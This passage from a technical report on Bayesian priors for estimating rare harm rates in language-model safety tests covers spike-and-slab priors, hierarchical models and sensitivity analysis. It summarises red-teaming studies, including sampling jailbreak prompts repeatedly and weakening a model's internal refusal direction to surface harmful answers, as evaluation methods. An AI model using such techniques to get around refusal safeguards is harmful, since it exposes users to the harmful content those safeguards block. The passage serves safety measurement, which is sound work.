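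Gelman and colleagues designed the default for other purposes and judged it by predictions on 45 public datasets, where Cauchy priors did better than normal and double-exponential ones. The rarest outcome in those datasets occurred in 13% of cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about rates of 1 in 10,000. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) found that, in a logistic regression on 55 lupus cases, a Cauchy prior of scale 2.5 on the slope carried only about as much information as two to six observations. That much information has little effect when both outcomes are common, but it can change the estimate a great deal if a test finds no harm.

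Gelman answered Ghosh and colleagues in a blog post, *cauchy priors for logistic regression coefficients* (2015). He no longer recommended the Cauchy as a first choice because he did not expect huge coefficients in recent applications. He also advised giving some thought to the expected scale, even when choosing a default prior.

### What the upper bound depends on

That advice matters most when a test finds no harmful outputs. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful output after 1,000 harmless outputs, for priors with two centres and two scales.

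| Centre of the prior | Scale on the log-odds | Bound, normal prior | Bound, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.174% | 0.150% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.129% | 0.111% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.025% | 0.023% |

For the same outputs, the Cauchy bounds range from 0.011% to 0.150%, a factor of about 14. Replacing the normal prior with the Cauchy prior changes the bound by a factor of at most 2.2. The change is largest for the most confident low prior, where the heavier upper tail offers some protection. At a scale of 2.5, the shape of the tail makes little difference.

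A larger scale is not always more cautious either. With the centre at 1 in 100,000, increasing the Cauchy prior's scale from 1 to 2.5 doubles the bound, because it makes higher rates more plausible. With the centre at 1 in 1,000, the same change lowers the bound by a quarter. The clean test has made higher rates unlikely, so the wider prior mostly adds posterior probability at lower rates. A developer could therefore get a smaller bound by choosing a wider prior and presenting it as an admission of ignorance.

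Heavy tails thus protect against an optimistic prior when the test finds several harmful outputs and the judge is reliable. If the test finds none, the bound still depends on the prior's centre and scale, which the analyst has to justify with evidence from outside the test.

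## Spike-and-slab priors and the claim that harm never happens

A developer may want to claim that a system never produces a certain kind of harm. None of the priors discussed so far can support that claim, because a continuous prior gives any single rate, including θ = 0, a probability of zero. As *Resolving the induction problem* (2020) notes for Beta priors, no number of clean outputs can change that. A spike-and-slab prior can support the claim, because it puts some probability on a rate of exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over other rates (the slab).

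### From clean outputs to a probability of zero

Let w be the prior probability of the spike, and let M be the probability that the slab gives to n outputs without harm. If g(θ) is the density of the slab,

M = ∫ (1 − θ)^n · g(θ) dθ

If the rate is exactly zero, a clean test is certain. Bayes' theorem then gives

Pr(θ = 0 | n clean outputs) = w / (w + (1 − w) · M)

For a uniform slab, M is 1/(n + 1). With half the prior on the spike, the posterior probability of a zero rate is therefore

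(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a prior puts half its probability on a harm rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly between 0 and 1, the posterior probability of a zero rate reaches 95% after only 18 clean outputs and 99.9% after 1,000. After 18 clean outputs, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore zero, whereas a uniform prior without the spike gives a bound of 14.6%.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the spike-and-slab prior to an old objection to the uniform prior. In 1847, Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 identical outcomes, the uniform prior still gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being the same. He thought this contradicted everyone's intuition. In 1932, Haldane, after whom the Beta(0, 0) prior is also named, proposed giving separate prior probability to the general law that all outcomes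 are the same. Jeffreys published a similar rule a year later. Under Haldane's prior, the probability that the next case breaks the pattern is 1/(n + 2)² instead of 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean outputs, that lowers the posterior mean harm rate from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million.

### Why the slab drives the answer

The Bayes factor for the spike is 1/M, the number of times more probable the clean test is under a zero rate than under the slab. For a Beta(1, b) slab it equals 1 + n/b, which mirrors a formula that Wagenmakers and colleagues give for success rates. A slab with a low mean has a large *b*, so the Bayes factor is small, as the table shows.

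| Slab | Chance of 1,000 clean outputs under the slab | Posterior probability of zero, starting from 50% | Posterior probability of zero, starting from 1% | Clean outputs needed to go from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 18 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1.8% | 98.2% | 36% | 115 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 9.0% | 91.7% | 10% | 1,782 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 50% | 66.7% | 2.0% | 17,982 |
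| Beta(1, 9999) | 91% | 52.4% | 1.1% | 179,982 |

The uniform slab puts 99% of its probability on rates above 1 in 100, where 1,000 clean outputs would be almost impossible. The clean test therefore rules out most of the slab and shifts probability to the spike. But the test mainly shows that the rate isn't high. Its result is only 1.1 times more probable if the rate is zero than if it is 1 in 10,000.

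The Beta(1, 999) slab has a mean of 1 in 1,000, a more plausible alternative to zero for a system close to release. With this slab, the same test raises the probability of a zero rate only from 50% to 67%. A more pessimistic slab makes a zero rate more probable after a clean test, so a developer who wants to report 99.9% could choose the uniform slab and call it neutral. The initial weight on the spike also matters, but with a uniform slab even a weight of 1% grows to 91%.

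Statisticians know both problems from testing whether an effect is exactly zero. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) asks how often anyone can distinguish a value of 0 from 0.0001. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that a Bayes factor in favour of exactly zero does not by itself show that an effect is negligible. In one example, widening the prior under the alternative hypothesis from a spread of 0.2 to 1.0 lowers the Bayes factor from 2.6 to 1.3.

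### What one harmful output does

A harmful output is impossible if the rate is exactly zero, so observing one reduces the posterior probability of the spike to zero, however large it was before, and leaves only the slab. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) works through the same result for a law that has held in every previous case. With a uniform slab and one harmful output in 1,000, the posterior is Beta(2, 1000), with a mean of 0.2%. The spike-and-slab estimate after a test with no harmful outputs was about 1 in a million, so one harmful output raises it roughly two thousandfold.

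Someone therefore has to confirm that the output is harmful. Suppose the judge flags one of 1,000 outputs, and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. A system that never produces harm would get exactly one flag in 37% of such tests. If the analyst includes false alarms in the model, the half-spike prior with a uniform slab still gives a 99.8% probability that the rate is zero. If she treats the flag as a confirmed harmful output, that probability is zero. The first answer depends on the uniform slab and the second assumes a perfect judge, so neither is satisfactory. Reading the flagged output is far more informative than either calculation.

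### The next million outputs

The spike affects predictions most when they cover far more outputs than the test did. The table gives predictions for the next million outputs after 1,000 clean ones under two spike-and-slab priors, alongside the earlier figures for the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

| Prior | Probability of no harm in the next million |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys | 3% |
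| Half on zero, half on a Beta(1, 999) slab | 67% |
| Half on zero, half on a uniform slab | 99.9% |

For m further outputs, the half-spike prior with a uniform slab gives

(n + 1)/(n + 2) + 1/(n + 2) · (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The first term is the posterior probability that the rate is zero, in which case harm never occurs. The second is the probability that the rate is positive but the next m outputs are all harmless. It shrinks towards zero as m grows, while the first does not depend on m. The predicted probability of no harm is therefore 99.9% whether m is a million, a billion or a trillion.

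Under the uniform prior, which has no spike, the predicted probability of a harmless run of length m falls towards zero as m grows. Before any testing, this prior gives a long harmless run a probability close to zero, while the half-spike prior gives it at least one half. An analyst who reports the 99.9% should therefore explain why a zero rate was plausible before testing.

### When a program may be perfect

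Engineers who assess safety-critical software have given the most developed answer to that question. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. They assume that failures can occur only if the software contains faults. A sufficiently simple program might have no relevant faults, and its failure rate would then be exactly zero.

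Littlewood and Rushby use the example of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. It had two parts, and either could shut down the reactor. The main part ran about 100,000 lines of code. Assessors did not think it plausible to claim that this code was entirely correct, so they required instead that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it had no design faults might have been possible. Littlewood and Rushby would express confidence in that claim as a probability, supported by a formal specification, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without failures.

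They also prove that if the main part of such a pair fails with known probability p, and the backup is imperfect with known probability q, then the whole system fails on a random demand with probability at most p · q. They reach this bound by assuming that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main part does. A language model with a very simple output filter could have a similar structure if the filter might be perfect at blocking one narrowly defined kind of harm. If the model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the filter is imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

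A probability of perfection is also useful for claims about a system's whole lifetime. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, calculate that 99% confidence in surviving 100 demands without failure requires a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and that 10,000 demands require about 1 in a million. By the same arithmetic, 99% confidence that a million outputs will all be harmless would require a harm rate of about 1 in 100 million, which is far too low to demonstrate by ordinary testing. An assessor who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can have the same confidence that it will survive any number of demands.

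Earlier products can supply evidence for the spike's weight. Zhao and colleagues treat a development process as a source of programs, some fraction of which are perfect. In one example, an assessor starts with a 5% chance that fewer than 90% of the programs are perfect and a 10% chance that fewer than 99% are. After ten similar products have each passed 10,000 tests without failure, the 5% falls to 2.1% under the least favourable prior that fits her beliefs. With 50 such products it falls to 0.05%, while giving each of the ten products a hundred times as many tests hardly changes the 2.1%. The example shows why the number of comparable products matters more than the length of each test, although it assumes that every imperfect product fails once in 1,000 demands, which Zhao and colleagues call unrealistic.

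A developer of general-purpose language models would struggle to assemble such a record. Williams and colleagues found several kinds of disallowed content in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the rate of those harms was above zero for at least one recent product.

The slab is as much of a problem for claims that software is perfect as it is in harm testing. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) require the assessor to state both how probable perfection is and which failure rates are likely if the program is imperfect. They doubt that anyone can give a complete distribution for those failure rates. If the assessor leaves the distribution unspecified, the slab may lie so close to zero that even an unlimited number of failure-free tests does not raise confidence in perfection. One response is to use the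 worst case over a set of priors, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) do for the probability of future operation without failure in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

### Whether a language model's harm rate can be zero

The software argument relies on the possibility that a program contains no faults. For a language model that samples its output at random, the equivalent would be that every harmful output has zero probability. Whether that is possible depends on how the system picks each token, or piece of text.

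The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a positive probability whenever its score is finite and T is above zero. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. If the judge would label at least one string within the length limit harmful, then θ is above zero for every prompt, though it may be extremely small. For example, a harmful answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a probability of 10^−300. Computer rounding can turn a very small probability into zero, but a developer is unlikely to base a safety claim on that.

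Many systems truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The system sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, so some strings become impossible. If a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 95% and the system uses top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the response will always begin with that token. Harmful answers that begin differently are then impossible, although the model could still begin a refusal and go on to comply.

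The harm rate is zero only if truncation removes every harmful string for every prompt in the population. Greedy decoding keeps only one token at each step, so apart from small variations between runs, each prompt has a harm rate of either zero or one, and the population average is zero only if no prompt leads to a harmful answer. Similarly, a program is perfect only if it handles every demand correctly. Assessors thought 100,000 lines of code were too complex to support a claim of perfection, and the claim is much less plausible for a model with billions of learned parameters. It could be stronger for a system that can only choose among a few dozen replies, because people have checked every one.

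Angell and colleagues provide evidence of how misleading a harmless answer can be. They compared one greedy answer per query with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0, both for Llama-3.1-8B, as described earlier, and for four other small models. Developers had trained all five models to refuse harmful requests. A trained judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful.

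| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Queries with no harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

Repeated sampling increased the number of queries with a harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60. If the judge's labels are right, the last column gives the largest share of queries that could have a harm rate of zero at this temperature. A 50% spike at zero for a randomly chosen query would therefore be too large for Llama-3.1-8B. The average rate over all 313 queries cannot be zero for any of the five models, because a single query with a positive rate makes the average positive.

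Judge errors could account for some of these results. With 10,000 answers per query, a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one flag for 63% of queries even if no answer were harmful. But if the judge had the same false-alarm rate for every model and query, the Olmo result would limit that rate to about 2 in 100,000, and false alarms would explain the flags on no more than 17.9% of queries for any model. The judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', so people would need to check the flagged answers to find out how many are false alarms.

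Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier, to estimate each query's harm probability. To make the altered model produce more harm, they weakened a direction in its internal activations associated with refusal. They tuned the strength of this change and how closely the altered model stayed to the original to reduce the error. Estimates from 1,000 of these samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found more queries with a positive harm probability using 500 of these samples than using 1,000 ordinary ones.

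For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was 5 in a trillion. Nobody could check that figure by ordinary sampling, because only about one answer in 200 billion would be harmful. If the figure is even roughly right, 10,000 ordinary answers would almost certainly all be harmless, and the half-spike prior with a uniform slab would then put a 99.99% probability on a rate of exactly zero. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was 0.0, which means the weighted samples contributed no measurable harm but does not prove that harmful answers are impossible. A paraphrase of the request raised the estimate to 0.14.

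### A narrow component near zero

If a rate of exactly zero is implausible, an analyst can replace the spike with a narrow range of very low rates. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) calls a program quasi-perfect if its failure rate is below some small number ε, chosen so that failure is unlikely over the system's life. Its example is a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years. An ε of 1 in 10,000 gives the system a 99% chance of meeting all 100 demands without failure. A language model that answers a million queries a day receives 100 of them in about nine seconds, so it would need a far smaller ε.

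The weights update as in any mixture. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) sets out the calculation for a prior with one component on a small interval and another on the remaining values. The table gives the results after 1,000 clean outputs for priors that put half their weight on a narrow component, uniform between zero and ε, and half on a uniform slab.

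| Component near zero | Its posterior probability | Probability of no harm in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Below 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Below 1 in a million | 99.9% | 63% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 1.0% |

The test supports all four components equally well, but their predictions for the next million outputs range from near certainty of no harm to near certainty of some. *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) argues that exact-zero hypotheses are usually good approximations to distributions tightly concentrated around zero. The approximation is good for the 1,000 outputs in the test, where a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually produce no harmful outputs. Over a million outputs, however, the same rate would produce about a hundred.

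A narrow component also responds less abruptly to a harmful output. If one of the 1,000 outputs is harmful, the probability of the component covering rates below 1 in 100 million falls from 50% to about 0.5%, while the probability of an exact spike falls to zero. But a narrow component does not solve the problem of the slab. With a Beta(1, 999) slab, a clean test still raises the component's probability only to 67%.

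An analyst who uses a narrow component should choose ε based on the number of outputs expected in use, and should register ε, the component's weight and the slab before the test. Evidence that the rate is likely to be below ε has to come from elsewhere, such as an analysis of a simple filter or importance sampling on the prompts that matter. If the system is expected to produce a million outputs, 1,000 clean test outputs are too few to provide that evidence.

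## From one rate to many prompts

Most harm tests sample several outputs from each of many prompts, so the analyst has to decide how the prompts' harm rates relate to one another. The analyst can assume that all prompts share one rate, give each prompt its own rate and its own prior, or choose something in between. When a test finds no harmful outputs, the first two options can give estimates that differ by a factor of about ninety, even with the same outputs and the same default prior.

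### How separate priors add up

Suppose a test takes 10 outputs from each of 100 prompts and finds no harm. If the analyst pools the outputs and gives their shared rate a Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), the posterior is Beta(0.5, 1000.5), with a mean of 0.05%. If she gives each prompt its own Jeffreys prior, each posterior is Beta(0.5, 10.5), with a mean of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The average rate over the 100 prompts has the same posterior mean, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.4% to 5.8%. With separate uniform priors, the mean would be 1/12, or 8.3%.

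One Jeffreys prior acts like half a harmful output and half a harmless one, so a hundred of them act like 50 of each. Adding the 1,000 harmless test outputs gives an estimated rate of 50/1,100, or 4.5%, with all 50 harmful outputs coming from the priors.

The result therefore depends on how the evaluator divides a fixed number of outputs among prompts. The table shows the estimated average rate for 1,000 clean outputs.

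| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Harmful outputs the Jeffreys priors count for | Mean, separate Jeffreys priors | Mean, separate uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.50% | 0.98% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 25% | 33% |

Using more prompts usually makes a test more informative about real use, but with separate priors it raises the estimate from a clean test.

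The narrow interval makes the 4.5% look precise. Each prompt's rate has a posterior standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and averaging 100 independent rates cuts this to 0.6. But if the prior puts too much weight on high rates for one prompt, it probably does so for the others, and averaging does not remove a shared error. Although each Jeffreys prior looks vague for its own prompt, the 100 priors together put the average rate between 43% and 57% with 95% probability before the test.

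The data rule out that claim. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal, so the chance of a clean test is at most (1 − average rate)^1000, whatever the individual rates are. If the average were 4.5%, that chance would be at most about 1 in 10^20. The rule-of-three limit of 0.3% therefore still applies to the average over these 100 prompts, and every value in the interval from the separate priors is more than ten times that limit.

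The same effect appears in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of two small language models on 64 prompts that try to get a model to write JavaScript code using packages that don't exist. Each prompt was run 25 times. For each model, a single uniform prior on the pooled outputs gave an attack success rate of 4%, the same as the observed rate, while a separate uniform prior for each prompt gave 7%. The estimate rises because the 64 separate priors add 64 successes and 64 failures to the data, which contain only about 64 successes in 1,600 outputs, and (64 + 64)/(1,600 + 128) is 7.4%. The intervals from the separate priors, 6% to 9% for one model and 6% to 7% for the other, exclude the observed rate.

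*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also gives each test item its own prior. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. These priors add up in the same way when an analyst averages over items.

Dividing one prior among the prompts does not solve the problem. If each of the 100 prompts gets a Beta(0.005, 0.005) prior, the average returns to 0.05%, but the 95% upper bound for a single prompt after ten clean outputs is absurdly low, at about 2 in a million.

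### Counting prompts that the model nearly always refuses

Separate priors also affect the count of risky prompts. Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Their paper first appeared in 2025, with Longjohn as first author. The 2026 version has a new title and adds two benchmarks for AI agents and a comparison of priors.

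Each request's refusal probability had its own Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which reflected a weak expectation that the model would either almost always refuse a request or almost always answer it. With greedy decoding, the model refused 98 of the 100 requests. With 50 outputs sampled per request at temperature 1.0, the most probable number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and at least one request had a very low refusal probability. Counting the requests with an observed refusal rate above 95%, which needs no prior, gave 95.

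The prior matters far more when there are fewer outputs. The table gives the posterior probability that a request's refusal probability is above 95%, given that the model has refused it every time.

| Outputs, all refusals | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 82% |
| 10 | 43% | 69% | 94% |
| 50 | 93% | 98% | 99.7% |

If a model refused all 100 requests every time, the same percentages would give the expected number of requests above the threshold. After ten outputs per request, an analyst could report 43 such requests under the uniform prior or 94 under Beta(0.1, 0.1).

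Kher and colleagues compared five priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), and measured how far each prior's estimated count was from the count without a prior. On JailbreakBench, the largest and smallest average errors differed by 65 requests after two outputs per request and by 60 after five. On a set of 27 questions for AI agents, the differences were 5.0 and 3.3 questions. The choice of prior mattered most on JailbreakBench because the threshold was high and the model refused nearly every request, as would usually be the case in a harm test on a well-behaved model.

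The paper mainly proposes sampling next from the prompt expected to reduce the uncertainty most. This method did not consistently make the estimates more or less dependent on the prior. On JailbreakBench, with 70 requests and an average of five outputs per request, the difference between priors was slightly larger with this method than with equal sampling.

### Letting the prompts share a distribution

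A hierarchical model avoids the choice between one rate and 100 unrelated rates. It assumes that the prompts' rates come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution from the test. For prompt j, with r_j harmful outputs among n_j, a standard version is

r_j ~ Binomial(n_j, θ_j)

log(θ_j / (1 − θ_j)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the log-odds of harmful output for a typical prompt, and τ is the standard deviation of the prompts' log-odds around μ. The analyst puts one prior on μ and one on τ, so the priors' total weight does not grow with the number of prompts.

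If τ is zero, all prompts have the same rate. If τ is very large, each prompt's estimate depends almost entirely on its own outputs. Values in between give partial pooling, in which each estimate lies between the prompt's observed rate and the typical rate. Suppose the typical rate is 1% and one prompt produced five harmful outputs out of ten. The most probable log-odds for that prompt correspond to a rate of about 1% if τ is 0.1, 3% if τ is 0.5, 19% if τ is 1 and 40% if τ is 2.

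*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), provides a framework and software for such models. Its examples measure capabilities rather than harm. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The prior on the overall log-odds was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus a small extra term for uncertainty. The prior on the spread between the two domains was half-normal (the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero) with a scale of 0.1.

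These priors hardly affected the results for the two domains because each domain had more than a thousand answers. The model estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw averages. On the log-odds scale, each rate is about 0.9 from their midpoint, nine times the scale of the prior on the spread, which favored a smaller difference.

A harm test with ten outputs per prompt provides far less data. Suppose an analyst used the same kind of priors for 100 prompts, and one prompt produced five harmful outputs while the other 99 produced none. The half-normal prior of scale 0.1 would keep the spread between prompts close to 0.1, so the estimated rate for the prompt with five harmful outputs would be about 1%. In another example, Luettgau and colleagues used a wider scale of 0.5 for differences between individual tasks, so an analyst should check which differences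 a scale describes before copying it.

The prior on the overall rate can also be too strong for rare harm. A normal prior on the log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts the rate of a typical prompt between 12% and 88% with 95% probability. That range is reasonable for many capability tests. But if 1,000 outputs are all harmless and every prompt has the same rate, this prior gives a posterior mean of about 0.5%, ten times the figure from a pooled Jeffreys prior. At that rate, it pulls the estimate upward about as much as five harmful outputs would, by the measure used earlier for heavy-tailed priors.

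Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what data the priors predict before fitting the model, which would expose this problem. They acknowledge that choosing a prior gives researchers some freedom, but argue that stating the prior openly lets others criticise it. They also prefer mildly informative priors that the data can overturn, although a clean test may not contain enough data to do so.

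In the third example from Luettgau and colleagues, four AI models attempted 165 tasks from a benchmark for AI agents, about ten times each, and for most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. The researchers therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and estimated the distribution's weight from the data, using a Gamma prior with a mean of 10. A low weight allows rates close to 0 and 1, while a high weight makes similar tasks have similar rates. Rates of harmful output could follow the same pattern across requests, with most near 0 and a few near 1, in which case a normal distribution of log-odds might describe them poorly.

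*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with bootstraps, which resample the observed data to estimate uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This result supports hierarchical models when data are scarce, but it is not a comparison of priors. A bootstrap requires no prior, but it cannot help when a test finds no harmful outputs, because every resample also contains none and gives a rate of zero.

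### The prior on variation between prompts

The prior on τ is the critical choice when there are few prompts or few harmful outputs. The table shows the effect of different spreads, assuming a typical prompt has a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Spread τ | Average rate over future prompts | Share of prompts with a rate above 1% | Chance that 10 outputs from each of 100 prompts are all harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
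| 0.5 | 0.011% | practically none | 89% |
| 1 | 0.016% | 2 in a million | 85% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 1.0% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.47% | 6.2% | 6% |

A test that finds no harmful output is less than twice as likely with a spread of 0.5 as with a spread of 2, so it is only weak evidence for the smaller spread. But the average rate is about six times higher with a spread of 2, because a small share of prompts causes most of the harm. The estimate for future prompts therefore depends heavily on how much prior probability the analyst gives to large spreads.

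Three common priors for τ differ widely on this. A half-Cauchy prior is the positive half of a Cauchy curve. Under a uniform prior, every spread up to some limit is equally likely.

| Prior on the spread τ | Prior probability that τ is above 2 |
|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | practically zero |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.006% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 4.6% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 16% |
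| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 30% |
| Uniform from 0 to 5 | 60% |

Statisticians disagree about the best default prior for the spread between prompts. Polson (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, argues that the half-Cauchy should replace the older inverse-gamma when an analyst needs a proper prior. The half-Cauchy behaves well when the true spread is close to zero and causes no serious problems elsewhere. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) reports advice that analyses with few studies should put most of the prior probability on small to large spreads and only a little on more extreme ones. A half-normal prior fits that advice more easily than a half-Cauchy because its tail is lighter. But what counts as extreme depends on the subject, and large differences between prompts may be normal in harm testing. In the study by Angell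 and colleagues, rewording one request changed its log-odds of harm by about 12, which would be practically impossible if the spread were 0.5.

A uniform prior with no upper limit may not remove the need to choose a scale. According to *An Objective Prior from a Scoring Rule* (2021), an improper prior on the spread will most likely give an improper posterior. *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) reports that Gelman suggested a uniform prior on the standard deviation when there are at least five groups, and explained that the posterior is improper with fewer than three.

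That advice concerns continuous measurements and does not carry over to a harm test that found no harmful output. As τ grows without limit, each prompt becomes either almost always harmless or almost always harmful. For a fixed μ, the chance that all 100 prompts are almost always harmless approaches 1 in 2^100. Because this limit is above zero, a uniform prior on τ with no upper bound still gives an improper posterior. Adding more prompts with no harmful output does not fix this. The analyst has to set an upper bound on τ or use a proper prior such as the half-normal or half-Cauchy, and then justify the bound or scale.

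### Grouping similar prompts

The hierarchical model above treats the prompts as separate draws from a population, but benchmarks often contain several versions of the same request. Llewellyn and colleagues converted the prompts of 15 benchmarks or benchmark subsets into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and found some clustering in every set. They developed a model that groups similar prompts and gives each group a single success rate.

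The model treats the number of groups as unknown. For n prompts, its prior for that number is one plus a draw from a binomial distribution with 50n trials and a probability of 0.01, capped at n. The expected number of groups is therefore about half the number of prompts. Each group's success rate has a separate uniform prior, and the final estimate is an average that weights all groups equally.

Llewellyn and colleagues applied the model to four kinds of attack, with 36 to 64 prompts each, on the small language models Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Its average prediction error was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that ignored the grouping. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. When they varied the priors on the number of groups and on the success rates, the results were stable under diffuse priors and changed only under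 particularly informative ones.

That check used attacks chosen because they sometimes succeeded, with observed success rates between 4% and 70%, so it does not cover clean tests. In a clean test, the effect of the uniform priors would accumulate across groups just as it does across prompts. With 100 prompts in 50 groups of two and ten clean outputs per prompt, each group has a posterior mean of 1/22, so the estimated average is about 4.5%.

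The model could in principle correct this by reducing the number of groups. A clean test has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 with one group and about 1 in 10^66 with 50, a difference large enough to outweigh the prior's concentration around 50. But the published method estimates the posterior from 10,000 values drawn from the prior on the number of groups. For 100 prompts, this prior puts 95% of its probability between about 37 and 65 groups, although Llewellyn and colleagues call this kind of prior relatively diffuse. Ten thousand draws would probably include none below 25, and with 25 or more groups the estimate could not fall below about 2.4%. An analyst with a clean test would need a different sampling method or a prior that allows for very few groups.

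### The average, the worst prompt and future prompts

These methods disagree partly because they estimate different quantities. Kher and colleagues estimate properties of a fixed benchmark, including the number of requests above a threshold and the lowest refusal probability among them. The overall rate in the *HiBayES* coding and reasoning example gives the two domains equal weight, although one has five times as many questions. Llewellyn and colleagues give groups of prompts equal weight, so ten near-copies of one request count once. For an attack on Mamba-2.8B that tries to elicit terminal control codes, the pooled success rate was 31%. Weighting the groups equally gave 25% or 26%, depending on the embedding, and 20% when people labelled the groups. An analyst could choose among these figures without changing a prior.

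For the test of 100 prompts with ten clean outputs each, the limits that need no prior also depend on which rate is being estimated. The 95% upper limit is 0.3% for the average over the 100 prompts and 26% for the worst of them, which is the exact limit from ten clean outputs. The limit is about 3% for the average over future prompts from the same population, because if 3% of prompts always led to harm and the rest never did, a random sample of 100 would miss all the harmful ones about 5% of the time. Taking more outputs from each prompt would not change that chance.

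A prior can lower the last two limits only by restricting how much the rate of harmful output varies between prompts. A single pooled rate gives every prompt, including the worst, the same estimate of 0.05%, while separate Jeffreys priors give the worst prompt a median rate of about 30%. A developer who reports 0.05% for future users is therefore assuming that the rate hardly varies between prompts. Testing more prompts, with fewer outputs from each, is the most direct way to check that assumption.

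## Running and reporting a prior sensitivity analysis

In a prior sensitivity analysis, an analyst recomputes a result under other priors to see how much it changes. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling* (2023) recommends this to researchers who cannot decide between several plausible priors. For a single harm rate, recomputing takes seconds, because a different Beta prior only changes the two numbers the analyst adds to the counts of harmful and harmless outputs. Choosing the alternative priors takes more care, since a developer can easily choose ones that all favour release.

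### Choosing the quantity and the alternatives

The analyst should first identify the number that the decision depends on, because a change of prior can affect some posterior summaries much more than others. After 1,000 harmless outputs, for example, switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the 95% upper bound by about a third, but makes the predicted chance of no harm in the next million outputs about thirty times higher. If the release rule compares the upper bound with a limit, the analyst should track how the bound changes across priors and whether it stays below the limit.

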